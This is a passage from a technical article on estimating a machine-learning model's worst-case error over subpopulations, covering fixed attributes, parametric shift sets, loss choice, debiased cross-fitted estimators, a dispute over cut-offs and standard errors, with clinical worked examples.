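The measure ignores the natural geometry of ages and places, as Li and colleagues concede. People aged 42 are likely to enter or leave a population along with those aged 41 and 43, but the definition allows a subpopulation that includes people aged 41 and 43 and leaves out those aged 42. Requiring subpopulations to be connected can change the result considerably. In the version of the age example where errors peak at both ends of the range instead of the middle, W_0.2 is 25.3%, and the worst fifth is the youngest tenth plus the oldest tenth. If a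 subpopulation had to be an unbroken range of ages, the worst fifth would be either the youngest or the oldest, with an error rate of 21.3%. Neither figure is obviously the right one, because a clinic could plausibly see mainly children and pensioners.

Researchers who train models to withstand distribution shift have met the same problem. *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) calls it over-pessimism, in which implausible populations dominate the worst case, and cites a remedy that allows only the proportions of whole groups to change. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) explains, for patient groups, that if the proportions can change without limit, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. For the four groups A to D, the worst case would be A's 40%, even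 if A were a thousandth of the population. Restricting changes to group proportions rules out implausible mixtures, but someone has to name the groups first, and a failure confined to part of one group is hidden by that group's average.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, allowing both the proportions of groups and the mix of cases within each group to change. In its experiments, even modest changes within minority groups could severely degrade the performance of existing robust training methods, which suggests that treating named groups as uniform is risky. Li and colleagues also point to work that uses people's annotations of the data to define subpopulations. These proposals all come from research on training, so a tester would have to adapt them to measure a finished model.

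### Holding some attributes fixed

Another way to exclude irrelevant mixtures is to hold some attributes fixed, which the method from Subbaswamy and colleagues allows. They tried it on a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and considered a change in how doctors order laboratory tests.

The tester sorts the variables into three sets. The fixed attributes, F, are the patient's demographics and disease status. The attribute that may change is whether a doctor ordered the test. Everything else, such as the test's result, depends on those two sets in the same way as before. Z consists of F and the test order together, so μ(Z) is the expected loss for patients with given demographics and disease status who did or didn't get the test. The distribution of the data is then a product of three parts:

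P(F) × P(test order | F) × P(everything else | F, test order)

Only the middle part may change. The average of the selection function *h*(Z) must equal α among patients with each value of F, not just in the whole population. If α is 0.2, the subpopulation includes a fifth of the septic women in their seventies, a fifth of the healthy men in their thirties, and so on.

Because each type of patient has its own cut-off, the single number η in the dual formula becomes a function η(F):

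worst case with F fixed = min over functions η(F) of E[ η(F) + (μ(Z) − η(F))₊/α ]

The best η(F) is the conditional risk that marks off the worst share α of patients with attributes F. In the earlier example with age and sex, women's error rate is three times men's at every age. With the age mix fixed, the cut-off at each age is the women's error rate, which rises from 7.5% for the youngest and oldest people to 45% at the median age. No one's error rate exceeds the cut-off for their age, so the second term is zero and the worst-case error rate of 20% is the average cut-off.

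Fixing attributes can only lower the worst case, since it removes subpopulations from the search. If F contains everything in Z, each type of person keeps its original share and the worst case equals the average. A tester who fixes too many attributes may therefore miss a real danger. For example, if the new hospital also has older patients, fixing age leaves out part of the change.

Fixing too few attributes causes a different problem. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of fixing disease status but not age. If doctors order more tests for older patients, selecting a subpopulation with more tests also makes it older, although a new testing policy would not change anyone's age. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a general condition for interpreting the evaluation's result as the effect of a new policy. The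 fixed attributes must account for whatever influences both the decision to test and its consequences. They must also come before that decision causally, so they can't include the test result.

### Limiting the change itself

Even with the right attributes fixed, the change in testing that hurts the model most may be absurd. Thams and colleagues show this with a simulation in which half the patients are sick and doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The model classifies every untested patient as healthy. For tested patients, it uses the test result but leans towards "sick", because doctors mostly test sick people. It therefore misclassifies every untested sick patient and about 69% of tested healthy ones, but makes few or no mistakes on other patients.

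The worst subpopulation with disease status fixed contains as many untested sick patients and tested healthy patients as its size allows. Their set-up gives these figures for different sizes:

| Share kept of the sick and of the healthy (α) | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 80% | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 53% |
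| Below 27% | 100% | 0% | 15% |

At a subpopulation size of 50%, doctors in the worst subpopulation already test healthy patients more often than sick ones. Below 27%, they test every healthy patient and no sick patient, which no hospital would do. A tester who chose α = 0.2 as a moderate size would get 15% accuracy, but under this unrealistic testing policy. Thams and colleagues say that it is often unclear what size is plausible for a conditional subpopulation.

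Their alternative is a parametric robustness set, in which the tester writes down the change as a formula with a few adjustable numbers and limits how far those numbers can move. For testing rates, the formula works on the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that a patient gets the test. One number, δ₀, changes the log-odds for everyone, and another, δ₁, adds a further change for sick patients only. Thams and colleagues imagine narrowing the limits in discussion with medical experts:

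1. With almost no limits, the worst case has an accuracy of 16%, and again doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick.
2. With δ₁ kept between −1 and 1, accuracy is 50%, but the worst case is that nobody gets a test.
3. With δ₁ set to zero and the overall testing rate allowed to fall by at most 20 percentage points, accuracy is 69%. Doctors test fewer patients of both kinds, which could plausibly happen at a hospital with a tighter budget.

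Keeping 80% of each disease group also gave 69%, but here the change is that doctors test more healthy patients and fewer sick ones. The same figure can result from a budget cut or an odd change in judgement, so a tester needs to see the change as well as the number.

Finding the worst setting directly is hard when there are many adjustable numbers. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the average loss near the original data by a quadratic formula, which a computer can maximise quickly. They calculate its slope and curvature from how the loss varies with the changing attribute among otherwise similar patients. In the testing example, if δ₀ is the only number that moves, the error rate in percent is approximately

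25.2 − 2.4δ₀ + 3.7δ₀²

At δ₀ = −1.05, which cuts overall testing from 50% to 30%, the approximation gives 31.8%, while the true value is 31.2%. The approximation becomes less reliable for larger changes.

In a larger experiment with synthetic faces, they let 31 numbers vary to find changes that would hurt a program classifying gender. On average, the changes they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. One such change is described concretely enough to debate. Among other things, it raises the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9%.

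This control requires knowing in advance what might change and writing it as a formula. Thams and colleagues warn that if the formula leaves out an important real change, the estimated worst case will be too optimistic. They consider the two approaches complementary. A parametric set works best for a specific concern that experts can judge, such as a new testing policy, while subpopulations are better for finding failures that nobody anticipated.

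### What counts as a bad prediction

The choice of loss affects both which people appear worst served and how high the worst-case loss is. Suppose a model gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. The 0–1 loss records only whether the answer the model rated more probable was right. Squared error is the square of the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and has no upper limit.

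| Probability given to the right answer | 0–1 loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

A model might be wrong 30% of the time on one group, always giving its chosen answer a probability of 60%, and wrong only 15% of the time on a second group, always giving its chosen answer a probability of 99%. The first group is worse off by 0–1 loss (0.30 against 0.15) and by squared error (0.22 against 0.15), but the second is worse off by cross-entropy (0.70 against 0.63). Cross-entropy may pick the right group if a doctor will check every low-confidence answer and act on every high-confidence one, but the error rate matters if software acts on the more probable answer regardless of confidence.

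Cross-entropy also depends on calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A tester can change a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the cross-entropy but not the model's top answer. In Li and colleagues' satellite comparison, the CLIP-based model had an average loss of 1.6, against 2.4 to 2.8 for its main rivals, so they reset its temperature until its average loss matched the highest among those rivals. They wanted to test whether they could identify the more robust model by its worst-case loss when its average loss gave it no advantage.

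However, giving models the same average loss doesn't make their worst cases fully comparable. If the adjustment lowers a model's confidence, all its losses move towards 4.13, the loss from guessing evenly among the 62 types of land use. The gap between its best- and worst-served groups then shrinks. Li and colleagues attribute part of one rival model's poor tail performance to overconfidence when it was wrong. Recalibrating every model in the same way before comparing them would help to separate overconfidence from an inability to recognise certain images.

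A few wrongly labelled cases can also distort the result, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that training for the worst case performed poorly and erratically on large real datasets, and that sensitivity to outliers was one direct cause. They changed the measure of risk so that training doesn't fit likely outliers. Averaging over people with the same Z gives a tester some protection, but not much when Z is detailed and the subpopulation is small. If the worst group contains 50 test cases and the model gave one mislabelled case a one-in-a-million chance of its recorded label, that case alone adds 0.28 to the group's average loss. Discarding the cases with the largest losses would prevent this distortion but might also remove the people the tester is looking for, so checking the labels of extreme cases by hand is safer.

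The 0–1 loss avoids this problem but treats all errors alike. In the hospital data that Subbaswamy and colleagues used, 2.1% of emergency visits involved sepsis. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be useless, yet its error rate would be only 2.1% overall and at most 21% in any tenth of the population. A tester can weight missed cases more heavily than false alarms, or include disease status in Z. Li and colleagues left a full study of 0–1 loss to future work because its all-or-nothing values also make μ(Z) harder to estimate.

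When a model predicts a quantity, the scale used to measure its errors also affects which subpopulation looks worst. Li and colleagues scored warfarin predictions by the squared error in the square root of the dose. Predicting 25 when the right dose is 16 then gives the same loss as predicting 64 when it is 49, although the errors are 9 and 15 units. Without the square root, the second loss would be almost three times the first, and patients who need high doses would be more likely to appear in the worst group.

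Some common measures of performance are not averages of individual losses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. It is defined over pairs of patients, so no single patient has an AUROC, and ranking people by μ(Z) doesn't find the group with the lowest AUROC. Suppose half the patients in one ward are sick, and the model scores every sick patient 0.4 and every healthy one 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses all the sick patients, so its error rate is 50%, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. In another ward, a tenth of the patients are sick and everyone scores 0.1. The error rate is 10%, but the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

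AFISP chooses the worst subset by expected loss and then reports that subset's AUROC. For the deterioration model, AUROC was 0.986 over all patients and 0.919 in the 5% with the worst expected loss. The second figure is correct for that subset, but another 5% of patients could have a lower AUROC.

### How small a group to protect

Li and colleagues suggest choosing α using a proxy group, a known group that the tester wants to be sure of covering. For warfarin, a tester might want the model to perform well for patients aged 50 or older of every race. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so the tester sets α to 5%. W_α then covers that group and every other group at least as large that Z can define. The data includes 4,788 patients, so the worst group contains about 240 people.

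The α needed to cover a group depends on the group's share of the test population, which may differ from its share of the people the model will serve. If a group makes up 10% of a city but only 3% of the test set, covering it requires an α of 3%.

If the main worry is a change in the mix of people, α can be chosen by another rule, based on the fact that no type of person can become more than 1/α times as common. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in the face benchmark IJB-A and 60% of the Rwandan parliamentarians in *Gender Shades*. That is almost 14 times the share, so a tester using IJB-A would have needed an α of about 7% or less to cover the parliamentarians. Both rules can require a smaller α than the test set can support, and Li and colleagues advise weighing the amount of data against the complexity of Z.

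A group smaller than α still gets a weaker guarantee, provided that losses are never negative. Take a group that Z can define, with share *g* and average loss *L*, and add other people until the combined subpopulation has share α. The original group makes up *g*/α of it. Since the people added have losses of at least zero, the combined average is at least *L* × *g*/α, and by definition it is at most W_α. Therefore

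*L* ≤ W_α × α/*g*

Suppose that W_0.1 is 25%. A group with 5% of the population could have an error rate as high as 50%, and a group with 2.5% could have one as high as 100%. For a group with 2%, the formula gives 125%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The ceiling based on the overall average has the same limitation. For a quantity that can't exceed 1, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that this ceiling gives no information about a group whose share of the population is smaller than the quantity's overall average.

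The limit is exact only if the model makes no mistakes on the people added. If the tester knows that the error rate is at least 10% for everyone, the limit is lower. The people added to the 5% group make up half of the combined subpopulation, so they contribute at least 5 percentage points of the 25%, and the group's own error rate can be at most 40%.

For groups that Z can define, the limit W_α × α/*g* is never looser than the average loss divided by *g*, because α × W_α can't exceed the average loss. For a group defined by an attribute the tester left out of Z, only the second limit, average loss divided by *g*, holds. If the model's average error rate is 4% and W_0.1 is 25%, a 5% group defined by Z can have an error rate of at most 50%, but a 5% group defined by an omitted attribute could have an error rate of 80%.

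## Estimating the worst case from a test set

The calculations so far assumed that the conditional risk μ(Z) is known, but a test set never contains it. Suppose Z is age, weight and a set of genetic markers, and the test set includes one 63-year-old woman with a particular weight and combination of markers. Under 0–1 loss, the tester observes either a 1 or a 0 for her. Either result is possible whether the model's error rate for people like her is 5% or 50%. As Jeong and Namkoong point out, CVaR in finance usually concerns a quantity that investors can observe, so this problem doesn't arise.

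The tester has to estimate μ(Z) by pooling people with similar attributes, and then account for the errors in that estimate. Ranking people by their observed losses doesn't work, since it gave a worst case of 100% in the age example. Averaging the losses of people with identical attributes works for the four groups A to D, but not when hardly any two people have the same Z.

### The procedure

The current version of Li and colleagues' procedure has seven steps:

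1. Collect test records that played no part in training the model, and compute the model's loss on each. Models usually do better on their own training data, so including it would make every group look better served than it is.
2. Divide the test records at random into equal parts, called folds, and set one fold aside.
3. On the other folds, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z alone. Its prediction for a person is the fitted risk, μ̂(Z).
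4. Still on the other folds, find the cut-off *q̂* that separates the highest α share of fitted risks from the rest.
5. In the fold set aside, calculate the worst case as if the fitted risks were the true ones, by averaging the highest α share of them. This is the plug-in estimate.
6. In the same fold, take everyone whose fitted risk is at or above *q̂*. Add up their observed losses minus their fitted risks, divide by α times the number of records in the fold, and add the result to the plug-in estimate. The total is the debiased estimate.
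7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results. This rotation is called cross-fitting.

As a formula, the estimate from one fold is

min over η of { η + mean[(μ̂(Z) − η)₊]/α } + mean[τ̂(Z)(loss − μ̂(Z))]

where the means are over the records in the fold, and τ̂(Z) is 1/α for people at or above the cut-off *q̂* and 0 for everyone else. The part with the minimum is the dual formula from earlier, with fitted risks in place of true ones.

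The regression in step 3 minimises squared error so that it estimates the model's error rate at each value of Z. If the model is wrong about 30% of people with some value of Z, the number *c* that minimises 0.3(1 − *c*)² + 0.7*c*² is 0.3, which is their error rate. Minimising absolute error would give 0, because most of these people have a loss of 0. The tester can use any machine-learning method that minimises squared error, and can compare several by how well they predict losses on held-out records.

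The regression also needs a separate loss for every record, which rules out AUROC. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025), which looks for subgroups where a model performs differently, also distinguishes metrics that give each record its own loss from those that don't.

The tester fits the regression and estimates the worst case on different records because a very flexible regression can reproduce every loss it was fitted to. On those same records, μ̂(Z) would be 1 for each person the model got wrong and 0 for everyone else. The worst tenth would then consist entirely of errors, and the correction would be zero because the fitted risks would match the observed losses. Rotating the folds lets the tester still use every record for both fitting and estimation.

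In their study of sepsis diagnosis, Subbaswamy and colleagues split a 10,000-patient test set into ten folds. They fitted the conditional risk with kernel ridge regression, which produces smooth curves, and chose its settings by splitting the fitting data again. The fitted risks don't depend on α, so they could reuse the same fit for every subpopulation size and recalculate only the cut-off. Li and colleagues add that finding the cut-off requires only people's attributes, not their losses. A hospital with thousands of patient records but few confirmed diagnoses could therefore use all the records for step 4.

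### Why the plug-in estimate fails

Suppose a model has an error rate of exactly 10% for everyone, so W_α is 10% at every subpopulation size. Suppose also that the regression's fitted risks vary around 10% with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. This is a realistic amount, since averaging the losses of 36 people at a time would produce about the same noise (√(0.1 × 0.9/36) = 0.05).

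The highest tenth of values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The plug-in estimate of the worst tenth is therefore

10% + 1.755 × 5% = 18.8%

The plug-in estimate of 18.8% is nearly twice the true figure, and the whole excess comes from selecting people whose fitted risks happened to be too high. A larger fold would not help, since the estimate would only vary less around 18.8%. Correcting it requires either a better fit or using the observed losses.

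The correction uses the observed losses. Noise alone determined who was in the top tenth, so these people are a random tenth of the population, and the model is wrong about 10% of them on average. Their fitted risks average 18.8%, so the correction averages −8.8 points and brings the expected estimate back to 10%.

The same noise affects any decision based on plug-in estimates. Li and colleagues also use the uncorrected plug-in estimate to estimate a certificate of robustness, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case is still acceptable. If the highest acceptable error rate were 15%, the plug-in estimate in this example would stay within it only for subpopulations of about 38% or more, even though the true worst case is acceptable at every size.

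### The correction in one fold

Suppose that in a more typical fold of 1,000 records, with α set to 0.1, exactly 100 people have fitted risks at or above the cut-off of 20%, and that their fitted risks average 24%. The plug-in estimate is the cut-off plus their average distance above it, 20% + 4% = 24%. The observed losses show that the model was wrong about 29 of these 100 people.

Each selected person has a weight of 1/α, or 10, in the correction, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The observed losses exceed the fitted risks by an average of 5 points, so the correction is

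10 × 100 × 5/1,000 = 5 points

and the debiased estimate is 24% + 5% = 29%. If this is one of five folds and the others give 26%, 31%, 27% and 28%, the final estimate is their average, 28.2%. Each fold has its own regression, which may select somewhat different kinds of people, so the 28.2% need not be the error rate of any single group.

How much the correction helps depends on what is wrong with the fit. Suppose that true error rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points, which makes the worst tenth's true average 28.8%. These are the estimates that a tester would get on average from various faulty fits:

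| Fault in the fitted risks | Plug-in estimate | Debiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| All 3 points too high | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Differences from the mean halved | 24.4% | 28.8% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 points | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 5 points | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Same fitted risk for everyone | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The correction completely removes errors that leave the ranking of people unchanged. Halving the differences between people's fitted risks is a common error of this kind, because many regression methods pull their predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise. Random noise changes the ranking, and in that case the debiased estimate is about as far below the truth as the plug-in estimate is above it. If the fitted risk is the same for everyone, the "worst" tenth is a random tenth, and no correction can recover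 the missing information.

A seemingly reasonable method can fail in this last way. In the age example, a linear regression of loss on age would fit a flat line, so both estimates for the worst tenth would be 13.3% instead of the true 27.6%.

### Where the correction comes from

Li and colleagues derive the correction from an influence function, a standard statistical tool. It measures how much a quantity such as W_α would change if the population contained slightly more people like one given record. For W_α, with *q* as the true cut-off, the influence of a record is

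[*q* + (μ(Z) − *q*)₊/α − W_α] + τ(Z)(loss − μ(Z))

The term in square brackets is the effect of the person's attributes on the mix of people. The final term is the effect of the person's loss on the conditional risk for people like them, and it is zero for anyone outside the worst group.

In the age example at α = 0.1, the cut-off is 25.25% and W_α is 27.6%. Adding one person of median age, where the error rate is 30%, to a population of 1,000 raises W_α by about 0.75 points if the model gets them wrong and lowers it by about 0.25 points if the model gets them right. Adding someone from either end of the age range lowers it by only about 0.002 points, whether or not the model gets them right. Almost all the information about the worst case therefore comes from the model's losses on people in or near the worst group.

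Step 6 adds this same final term to the plug-in estimate. The term cancels most of the error that arises when the fitted risks are slightly wrong. If the fitted risks are correct, it averages zero, because people's losses average out to their conditional risk, so adding it doesn't shift the estimate on average.

To see why, suppose that the fitted risk of people with attributes Z is too high by a small amount *d*(Z). This error also shifts the best η in the dual formula, but Danskin's theorem implies that, for small errors, the minimum changes as if η were fixed. The plug-in estimate is therefore too high by approximately the average of *d*(Z) in the worst group. The observed losses in that group are lower than the fitted risks by the same average amount, so adding the correction removes the error.

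The remaining error comes from people placed on the wrong side of the cut-off. If errors in the fit are small, few people are misplaced, and their true risks are close to the cut-off, so including or excluding them makes little difference. Halving the errors in the fit halves both the number of misplaced people and the typical error each one adds, so the remaining error falls to about a quarter. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. It lets the debiased estimate converge on the true worst case faster than the regression converges on the true conditional risk.

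Jeong and Namkoong found a similar stability in practice when they estimated worst-case treatment effects in a US survey experiment with 20,783 responses. Some people were asked about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". They fitted the effect of the wording with linear models, random forests and boosted trees. The fitted effects differed between methods by a factor of up to 25, but the debiased worst-case estimates were close together. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because all three methods could miss the same group.

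### Which way the estimate errs

A short derivation from the formula gives a simpler way to read the debiased estimate. Suppose that the selected people make up exactly a share α of the fold. The plug-in estimate is then their average fitted risk, and the correction is their average observed loss minus their average fitted risk. The fitted risks cancel:

debiased estimate = average observed loss of the selected people

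In the fold of 1,000 records, the 29% estimate is the share of the 100 selected people whom the model got wrong. The regression serves only to select those people.

Because the regression used other folds, the losses in this fold had no effect on the selection. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true average risk of the selected group. That group has share α and is defined by Z, so it is one of the candidates that W_α covers, and its average risk can't exceed the highest among them. Hence

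expected debiased estimate ≤ W_α

A poor fit selects the wrong people, which always biases the estimate downward. This is why no debiased figure in the table exceeds 28.8%, while the plug-in figures fall both above and below it. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a common cause of underestimation is smoothing in the regression, which may hide a small region of high loss, particularly when the subpopulation size is small.

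The guarantee holds only on average, so an individual estimate can still be too high if the model happened to make unusually many mistakes on the selected people. A tester who tries several regressions and reports the highest estimate loses the guarantee, because the losses have then influenced the selection. The guarantee also depends on selecting a share α of the records, and a cut-off from other folds rarely selects exactly that share. Ranking the fold's records by fitted risk and taking the top 100 solves this without using the fold's losses.

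*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves a closely related theorem about the average effect of a policy on the people it serves worst, where a negative effect is harmful. Even when the fitted treatment effects are wrong, a debiased estimate still gives a valid one-sided bound in large samples, provided that another part of the fit, such as the probability of receiving the treatment, is right. The true worst-case effect is then at least as bad as the estimate.

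Kallus used this to justify a deliberately crude fit, a plain linear regression for the effects. He used data from a French experiment with job-search counselling to study the effect of replacing a privately run programme with a publicly run one. On average, the change raised the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, although the confidence interval included zero. At 90% confidence, he found a subpopulation of 56% of job-seekers for whom the change was harmful on average. When he repeated the analysis with only four of the attributes, he detected no significant risk.

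A high debiased estimate is credible even if the regression is poor, because the tester has found a group with high observed losses, although those losses could be high by chance. A low estimate is harder to interpret, because the model may perform well for everyone, or the regression may have missed the people for whom the model performs badly.

W_α can't fall as the subpopulation size gets smaller, but debiased estimates computed separately for each size sometimes do. For instance, a tester might get 27% at α = 0.2 and 26% at α = 0.15. Kallus recommends sorting the estimates into the right order, which would swap these two, and notes that this can only improve them.

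### When many people have the same fitted risk

The correction can go wrong if Z has only a few possible values, because many people may then have the same fitted risk at the cut-off. In the earlier example with groups A to D, A is 5% of the population and has a 40% error rate, while B is 15% and has a 20% error rate. The worst tenth is all of A and a third of B, so its error rate is 30%.

Suppose the regression is correct for every group except B, which it estimates at 22% instead of 20%. The plug-in estimate is (5 × 40 + 5 × 22)/10 = 31%, so the correction should be −1 point. However, everyone in B is at the cut-off, and step 6 selects all of them. The correction is therefore 10 × 0.15 × (20 − 22) = −3 points, and the debiased estimate is 28%, which is further from the truth than the plug-in estimate.

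The theory behind Li and colleagues' estimate excludes this case by assuming that risks vary smoothly around the cut-off. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle it by adding a tiny random number to each fitted risk to break ties. About a third of B is then above the cut-off, the correction is −1 point, and the estimate is 30%. They prove that random numbers between 0 and ε can change the worst case by at most ε. In the sepsis study, they set ε to 0.00001.

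### A dispute over the cut-off

Li and colleagues used only the plug-in estimate when they first presented their method in 2021. The estimator from Subbaswamy and colleagues already had a correction. Li and colleagues added one in their longer paper, and argued that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator was not really debiased and that the proof behind it was wrong.

When no attributes are held fixed, Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimate for one fold is

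η̂ + mean[(μ̂(Z) − η̂)₊]/α + mean[1{μ̂(Z) ≥ η̂}(loss − μ̂(Z))]/α

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and η̂ is the cut-off calculated on the other folds. In the notation used above, Li and colleagues' estimate is

min over η of { η + mean[(μ̂(Z) − η)₊]/α } + mean[1{μ̂(Z) ≥ *q̂*}(loss − μ̂(Z))]/α

*q̂* and η̂ both estimate the same cut-off, so the corrections are essentially identical. The plug-in parts differ because Li and colleagues find the best η again within the fold, while Subbaswamy and colleagues keep the one from the other folds.

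Li and colleagues object that η̂ is then also fitted and has its own errors, and that the correction deals only with errors in μ̂. They also point out that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which is about minimisation, although the formula contains no minimum.

The remark about Danskin's theorem is fair, but the main objection seems mistaken. Suppose the fitted risks are right and the cut-off η̂ is too high by a small amount δ. The first term of the formula rises by δ, and the second falls by δ times the share of people above the cut-off, divided by α. At the correct cut-off that share is α, so the two changes cancel. The correction still averages zero because the fitted risks are right. Small errors in η̂ therefore need no correction of their own. Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof contains this step, which relies on the selected share being α, not on Danskin's theorem.

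In the age example with α = 0.1, setting the cut-off one percentage point too low raises the estimate by only 0.11 points, and setting it half a point too low raises it by 0.03.

Kallus provides independent support with an estimator for treatment effects that also takes the cut-off from other folds and treats it as a separate fitted quantity. He proves that small errors in the cut-off and in the fitted effects have no first-order influence on the result, and concludes that a rough estimate of the cut-off is good enough.

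The two estimates are also very close in practice. Suppose a fold contains 1,000 records, α is 0.1, and the cut-off from the other folds selects 110 people instead of 100, a typical discrepancy for a fold of this size. Both methods add up the observed losses of all 110, subtract an allowance for the ten extra people, and divide by 100. Li and colleagues subtract the fitted risks of the ten lowest-ranked of the 110, and Subbaswamy and colleagues subtract ten times the cut-off.

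In the age example, those ten people have fitted risks about 0.22 points above the cut-off on average, if the fit is accurate. Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimate is therefore higher by 10 × 0.22/100, or about 0.02 points. It is never lower than the other method's estimate if both use the same fit and cut-off, because the other method minimises over η. When the true error rate is 28%, the standard error of a rate measured on 100 people is about 4.5 points, which is about 200 times the difference between the methods.

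The choice matters more when the tester holds some attributes F fixed, because the cut-off is then a function η(F). If almost every patient has a different combination of fixed attributes, minimising within the fold would set each patient's cut-off to their own fitted risk. Nobody would be above their cut-off, and the plug-in part would shrink to the average fitted risk of the whole fold. Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this by fitting η(F) on the other folds with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile from other variables. Here it estimates the level that the riskiest share α of similar patients exceeds. Li and colleagues' formula does not cover this kind of test because it has a single cut-off for everyone.

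## How much data the estimate needs and how it goes wrong

In the fold of 1,000 records from the previous section, the debiased estimate was 29%, the share of the 100 selected people whom the model got wrong. Another 1,000 records would have given a somewhat different figure. Li and colleagues and Subbaswamy and colleagues both give formulas for the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from one test set to another. The standard error doesn't account for a regression that selects the wrong people, and more data won't fix that problem if the regression is of the wrong kind.

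### The standard error

Li and colleagues' formula uses the variance, written Var, which is the average squared distance from the mean. With *q* as the cut-off and *n* as the number of records,

standard error = √(σ²/*n*), where σ² = Var((μ(Z) − *q*)₊)/α² + Var(τ(Z)(loss − μ(Z)))

The first term comes from random variation in the mix of people, since a test set may contain more or fewer very high-risk people than the population does. The second comes from random variation in the losses of the worst group, because τ(Z) is 1/α for its members and zero for everyone else. The tester replaces μ(Z) with the fitted risks.

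In the example, the fitted risks of the 100 selected people are on average 0.04 above the cut-off. Suppose that their standard deviation is 0.03. The other 900 people contribute zero, so the variance over the whole fold is

0.1 × (0.04² + 0.03²) − 0.004² = 0.00023

Dividing by α², which is 0.01, gives 0.023. The model was wrong about 29% of the selected people, so their losses have a variance of 0.29 × 0.71, or 0.206. Each has a weight of 10, and together they make up a tenth of the fold, so their losses contribute about 10² × 0.1 × 0.206 = 2.06. The total is 2.08, and the standard error is √(2.08/1,000), or about 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 20% to 38%.

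That is a wide range for a test set of 1,000, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the losses of 100 people. The mix of people contributes only about 1% of the variance. For 0–1 loss, a tester can therefore get a good approximation from the ordinary formula for an error rate measured on α*n* people:

standard error ≈ √(error rate × (1 − error rate)/(α*n*))

Subbaswamy and colleagues calculate the standard error slightly differently, by averaging the squared influence of every record, but in this example their method also gives 4.6 points. With cross-fitting, *n* is the total number of records across all folds. Five folds of 1,000 records would narrow the interval to about 4 points either way, and 10,000 records in total would narrow it to about 2.8.

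These intervals assume that the estimate's error follows a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption when the selected group is very small. If α is 0.01, only ten people are selected from a fold of 1,000. If the model happens to be right about all ten, the formula gives an interval of almost no width around an error rate of 0%. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their toolbox for accuracy and similar measures, runs from 0% to 28%. For the 29 errors among 100 people, the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 39%, which is close to the formula's interval.

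Some error bars on worst-case estimates reflect only random choices made when the method is run. In their plots for warfarin dosing and satellite images, for example, Li and colleagues show 95% intervals over 50 runs with different random seeds. These intervals would shrink towards zero with enough runs, even on a tiny data set, so they don't show how much the result might change with other patients or images.

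### How the number of records depends on α

For ordinary losses, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/α, so halving the subpopulation size α doubles the number of records needed. The variance formula divides by α², but only a share α of the records have a weight above zero, which cancels one factor of α. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the variance grows in proportion to 1/α², which would mean four times as many records for each halving, but this is too pessimistic for ordinary losses.

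If the error rate in the worst group is 29%, these are the approximate numbers of records for a given precision:

| Subpopulation size (α) | For ±5 points | For ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 630 | 1,800 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 4,400 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 8,800 |
| 5% | 6,300 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 32,000 | 88,000 |

The figures are minimums because they assume the regression has already found the right people. A smaller group also gives the regression fewer examples to learn from.

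Testers often want to know how far the worst case exceeds the average, but the two estimates are not independent because they come from the same records. Kallus recommends taking the difference between each record's contributions to the two estimates and calculating the standard error of those differences. Suppose the model was wrong about 133 of the 1,000 people in the fold, so the gap is 29 − 13.3 = 15.7 points. Treating the estimates as independent would give a standard error of 4.7 points for the gap, while using the differences gives 4.3. The advantage is greater when α is close to 1, because the worst group is then nearly the whole population and the gap can vary very little.

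When real records are scarce, some researchers generate artificial ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues train a generative model on the test set and use it to produce extra cases from a small subgroup. The generator learns patterns from the whole test set and applies them where there are few records. In their experiments, this method estimated performance on minority groups more accurately than the real test data alone.

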